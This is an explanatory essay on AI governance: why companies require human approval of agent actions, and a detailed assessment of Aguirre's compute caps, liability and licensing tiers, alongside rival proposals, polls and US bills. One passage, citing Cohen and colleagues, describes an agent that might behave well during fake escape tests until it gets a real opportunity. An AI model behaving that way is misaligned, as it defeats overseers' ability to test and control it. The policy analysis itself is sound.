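A company may require approval because its agent makes mistakes, or because it fears what a competent agent could do. Both reasons lead to the same rule today, but they may lead to different rules as agents improve. Suppose an approval costs the parcel company $3 of a manager's time and always catches a bad action. If one action in 100 goes wrong and costs $500, each approval prevents $5 in losses on average, and the company keeps the rule. If a better model errs only once in 1,000 actions, each approval prevents only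 50 cents in losses, and the company drops the rule.

Now suppose one action in a million would also do $10 million of damage to other people. Catching those actions is worth another $10 per approval, so the rule is still worth having for society as a whole. But the company saves none of that $10 unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the damage. The manager can also learn almost nothing about an event that rare from the company's ordinary error rate, and could stop checking after a long run of good results while the larger danger remained.

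Limits kept for reliability already show signs of loosening in this way. One IBM developer worried less about an agent making up requests to other programs because, with the larger models, agents "don't hallucinate anymore". Anthropic's staff intervened less often as their agent succeeded more often. The ten-step limit could also loosen, since an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has the same 90% chance of success over 100 steps as a 99% agent has over ten.

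Pan and colleagues think that human approval may nevertheless last as a deliberate design principle. This is plausible where the agent lacks an expert's knowledge, or where nobody can check the result quickly. For example, the agent that prepares insurance requests got feedback only later, through consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. But Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, before the large gains of 2026, and nobody has repeated the survey, so it is unknown whether companies have kept the ten-step limits with better models.

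Limits that a company keeps for safety are harder to find. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after a research model gained internet access, is one example, though it concerned training and not a product. Kavukcuoglu gave another when he said that Google would not entirely give up human oversight, to prevent AI far more capable than people from escaping control, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interview. Preventing escape is the right kind of reason for a limit, because it applies more strongly as the systems improve. But "not entirely" sets no minimum, so Google could reduce the share of code changes that a person steers from 88% to 5% and still keep the promise.

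Eleven of the 35 IBM developers ranked risks partly by the penalties for breaking rules such as the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act. Where the law requires a person to check a model's decisions, a more accurate model would not remove that duty, though lawmakers could repeal it.

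## Anthony Aguirre's plan to enforce the limits by law

A law requiring human approval would bind every parcel company, so none would lose customers to a rival whose agent didn't wait for a manager. The fullest plan for such laws comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark leads. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence and allow expert-level general agents only if their developers can show that people control them, while letting companies continue to build tools.

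### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because they could replace people outright. In his scheme, a system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it can do and learn tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks.

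| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Strong | 2 |
| MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being told the rules | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |

A system's tier is the number of the three properties in which it is strong. Aguirre calls systems in the lower tiers tools, though he does not claim they are harmless. He compares them to chainsaws, and systems strong in all three properties to pet tigers.

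A regulator could dispute some of these gradings. MuZero can learn many games but cannot draft a letter, so calling it strongly general overstates its range. A larger problem is that Aguirre wrote in March 2025, when no product clearly had all three properties. By late 2026, companies were selling general agents that could work on software for hours and match experts in several fields. Those agents probably belong in the third tier, so a law based on his scheme would now have to deal with products people already use.

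### Counting and capping computation

The first measure is to count computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. Software is easy to copy and hide, but the chips for this much arithmetic are expensive, and very few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of these chips.

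Developers would report any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, about the combined speed of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They could submit estimates at first. Later, each of a model's outputs would carry a cryptographic record of the computation behind it.

The total includes the computation used to train other models that contributed to the result. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a large model and then another 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> on training a small one to imitate it. The small model's total is 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup>, so the developer cannot get under a limit by selling only the imitation.

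Although reporting would not prevent anyone from building an agent, it would let firms know when a rival has stopped holding back. Firms need to know this if they are holding back only as long as their rivals do.

The second measure caps computation, initially at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach the running cap, and would take almost four months to reach the training cap. Aguirre set the training cap above the computation used to train any model by March 2025.

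How much the running cap restricts a model depends on how the model works. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, needed about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second to solve certain visual puzzles as fast as a person. The cap would hold such a system to roughly human speed. The original GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, so a similar system could run some 30,000 times faster than a person and still comply.

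The chips would help enforce the caps. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set amount of computation until a licensing body sent a new permit. Inspectors could check its location by timing its replies. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.

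Without a cap, a company that stops at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP falls behind one that continues to 10<sup>28</sup>. An enforced cap stops both at the same limit and gives them more reason to spend money on smaller, more specialised systems. Aguirre adds that caps would favour collections of services like Drexler's, which take more engineering than one very large network. Companies could still compete below the caps by making their systems more autonomous. Aguirre accepts that a computation limit is crude and would not stop a dangerous general agent unless the limit were quite low.

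### Liability and approval

Aguirre's plan uses liability to deal with autonomy. Usually, a person harmed by a product has to show that a particular company was at fault. Under strict liability, which courts apply to explosives and wild animals, a company pays even if it was careful. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and hold every company responsible for such a system jointly liable. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop a dangerous project.

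A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it could be reliably controlled. A developer would therefore save money by limiting its system's intelligence, generality or autonomy.

Strict liability also changes the incentives for a company that uses an agent. The parcel company would keep paying $3 for each of its manager's approvals even if most of the damage they prevented was to other people, because it would be liable for that damage. In the two-firm game, a builder that had to cover its rival's loss of 3 as well as its own would be 2 worse off by building.

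Liability is a weak deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $50 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so nobody should build it. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion and it builds the agent. Personal and criminal penalties close part of this gap. Aguirre writes that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale harm, but lawmakers could pass it quickly, before anyone had written detailed technical standards. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect.

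The last measure is therefore licensing, with stricter requirements for systems that combine more of the properties. It relies on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system's risk stays below a set level.

| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | A safety case for some uses |
| 2 | Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
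| 3 | All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any system above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A company in a hurry would have a reason to stay in tier 2, where it could begin training as soon as it registered. Aguirre would make exceptions for especially dangerous subjects. For instance, an expert system for virology might belong in a higher tier even if it were narrow and only gave advice.

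### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the computation needed has historically fallen by a factor of three per year. At that rate, a training run at Aguirre's cap in December 2026 would match one that used nearly seven times the cap when he published his plan. By 2035, one H100 chip could do in about six and a half months what took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2025, so regulators would have to monitor individual chips.

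The liability rules would go out of date sooner. Aguirre would also exempt systems that use little computation from strict liability, and suggests a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. Abilities that required 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in March 2025 would require a tenth as much about two years later. Unless regulators lowered the threshold, an agent with all three properties could then qualify for the exemption.

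Aguirre expects this problem and would let an international agency lower the caps. He accepts that computation may eventually become a poor measure of danger, in which case regulators would have to test for abilities directly. He argues that the caps would still gain time. How much is uncertain, because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

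### Adding autonomy after approval

A scaffold can turn an approved tool into an agent, as AutoGPT did with GPT-4. Under Aguirre's definitions, a system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it act, and as passive only if it would still be largely unable to act after modest changes. A developer therefore could not win approval for an unscaffolded model and then rely on customers to add the scaffold.

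The definitions close this loophole, but they leave few systems that qualify as passive. GPT-4 worked poorly as an agent when run in AutoGPT's simple loop, so Aguirre could reasonably grade it as weak in autonomy. A leading model of 2026 works well as an agent in the same loop, so it would count as autonomous even if its developer sold it only as a chatbot. His definition may therefore exclude nearly all tools of the most useful kind in his scheme, general experts that only advise.

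Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that increasing one of the properties tends to increase the others. He suggests training systems with little ability to plan ahead, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. MONA and Scientist AI are attempts at something similar. His tiers would give companies a commercial reason to develop these methods, since a method that worked would move a product from tier 3 to tier 2.

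### What counts as control

Aguirre also counts some agents as tools, provided that people have guaranteed control over them. Tegmark's definition of a tool is at least as broad. Critics object that "build tools" then means little more than "build AI safely". Tegmark replies that the definition still excludes some systems, because a company would have to give quantitative proof of control before selling its system.

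Aguirre wants a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aircraft engineers can estimate one by testing parts until they break and counting the failures, but nobody has a comparable method for a general agent. Bengio and colleagues cannot calculate the two quantities in their own safety bound. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs, for instance that people can always shut a system down. Such proofs exist for short programs and simple properties, and AI is making proofs much easier to produce. But somebody still has to define control mathematically, and a system could satisfy a bad definition without being under control, just as it can satisfy a bad proxy without achieving the intended goal.

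Until that changes, a strict regulator would approve no tier-3 systems. Aguirre would accept this, but a regulator under pressure from industry might approve systems based on numbers that nobody could check.

### Rival states

A national law does not bind developers abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

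Under Aguirre's plan, the US government would first pause training runs above the cap, but could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. The countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Chips would send data on their use directly to this agency, and countries that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced chips.

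Aguirre thinks that verification needs the cooperation of only a few large companies and that current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. They regard remote checks as immature, and they want inspectors to have physical access to the chips and governments to find those already sold. Their caution seems justified, because an owner who wants to evade a limit can refuse to install the software that imposes it.

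A government also needs a reason to agree, which verification does not provide. Aguirre argues that general agents would absorb power instead of granting it, so a state that built them would risk losing control of its own territory. Tegmark's "suicide race" rests on the same belief. President Trump has taken the opposite view, saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

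### What people would give up

At a conference in Lisbon in 2024, Tegmark called artificial general intelligence "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports. Aguirre argues more fully that it is unnecessary, claiming that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, so the caps would not affect systems like it, which human scientists could use to speed up their own work. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

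AlphaFold is good evidence for problems of its kind, but Webb's figure is only an opinion. Much of the progress in mathematics in 2026 came from general models far more capable than GPT-4, which suggests that keeping general models near their 2025 level would have meant less progress. These results do not show that autonomy was necessary, because a mathematician could have put the same questions to a model that only gives answers.

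Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. He argues that waiting is still better, because people can build general agents later if they learn to do it safely, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. He adds that almost everyone would still get the benefits, but that depends on how long the wait is. About 60 million people die each year, so cures delayed by ten years would come too late for some 600 million, though nobody knows how many of them faster research would have saved. The argument is strong if the danger is large and a decade of research would reduce it, and much weaker otherwise.

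### Two stricter proposals

Michael Cohen, who designed Boxed Myopic AI, would regulate how far ahead a system plans. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* that he wrote with Kolt, Bengio and others, proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It also calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

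They argue that nobody can test such an agent safely. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's institute at Berkeley, explains that to find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it a real opportunity, which it might take. If the opportunity is fake, an agent that notices may behave well until it gets a real one. Aguirre's third tier would allow such an agent if its developer could guarantee control, whereas Cohen and colleagues would not let the developer build it.

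This proposal addresses the cause of the worry about instrumental goals more directly, since an agent that plans only a minute ahead has little use for power next year. It would also leave general systems with short planning horizons legal. But regulators have no way to measure a trained network's planning horizon, so they would have to rely largely on controlling resources they can count, such as chips, as in Aguirre's plan.

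Scher and colleagues propose an international halt instead. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. To keep better algorithms from undermining these limits, governments would also prohibit some AI research and interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

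People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the limits don't depend on autonomy, so the halt would stop a very large new model that only gave advice while allowing agents built on old models to keep running. The halt would be harder to evade than Aguirre's plan, but it would restrict research much more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring, and that the political will for such an agreement did not exist when they wrote.

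### Public support

Aguirre and Tegmark signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, which calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It also says that highly autonomous systems need independent review before development unless it is obvious that people can control them. By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, including Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

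Signing the declaration does not commit anyone to a particular law. Mustafa Suleyman signed it even though it opposes systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, and he had said in 2025 that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also signed, but Roll Call reports that he called for "a more measured approach" when members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence in September.

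The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Of these voters, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, while 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The poll also found that 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, and 77% wanted highly autonomous systems reviewed before development.

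These majorities are large, and on the main question they included most of Trump's voters. But the institute campaigns for these policies, and its question combined human control with child protection, privacy and corporate accountability. Voters who cared about only one of these had reason to choose the whole package. The poll is good evidence that voters like the principle, but since none of the published questions covered what people would give up, such as an agent they already used or a faster cure, it is weak evidence that they would accept such losses.

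### Bills and existing laws

The bill closest to Aguirre's aim, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes further than his plan in one respect. Independent senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic congressman Greg Casar proposed it in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution.

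Their summary defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because this definition does not require autonomy, the bill could ban a general expert that only answers questions, which Aguirre would allow in tier 2, and perhaps some models already on sale. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

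Other bills would require less. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make the largest developers submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would apply above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and CongressDocket reports that its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation. This makes the definition similar to Aguirre's combination of properties. The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with agents directly, but Common Dreams reports that its guidelines for deploying them would be voluntary.

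Two American states have already passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company can meet these requirements while selling an agent with any degree of autonomy. The European Union's AI Act is broader, but Aguirre points out that it does not treat artificial general intelligence or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

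### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that want to slow down could try to agree on limits without waiting for a law. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, claiming that they had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

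The lawsuit's threat of damages gives the companies a reason to avoid even discussing a joint limit, although the suit does not show that they had a binding agreement or that a court would find one illegal. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Hawley told a Senate hearing that he would never agree to an exemption.

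The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking governments to support a global effort. A law like Aguirre's would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute do not need to make a deal with one another. But it would need the support of a government whose president has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy.
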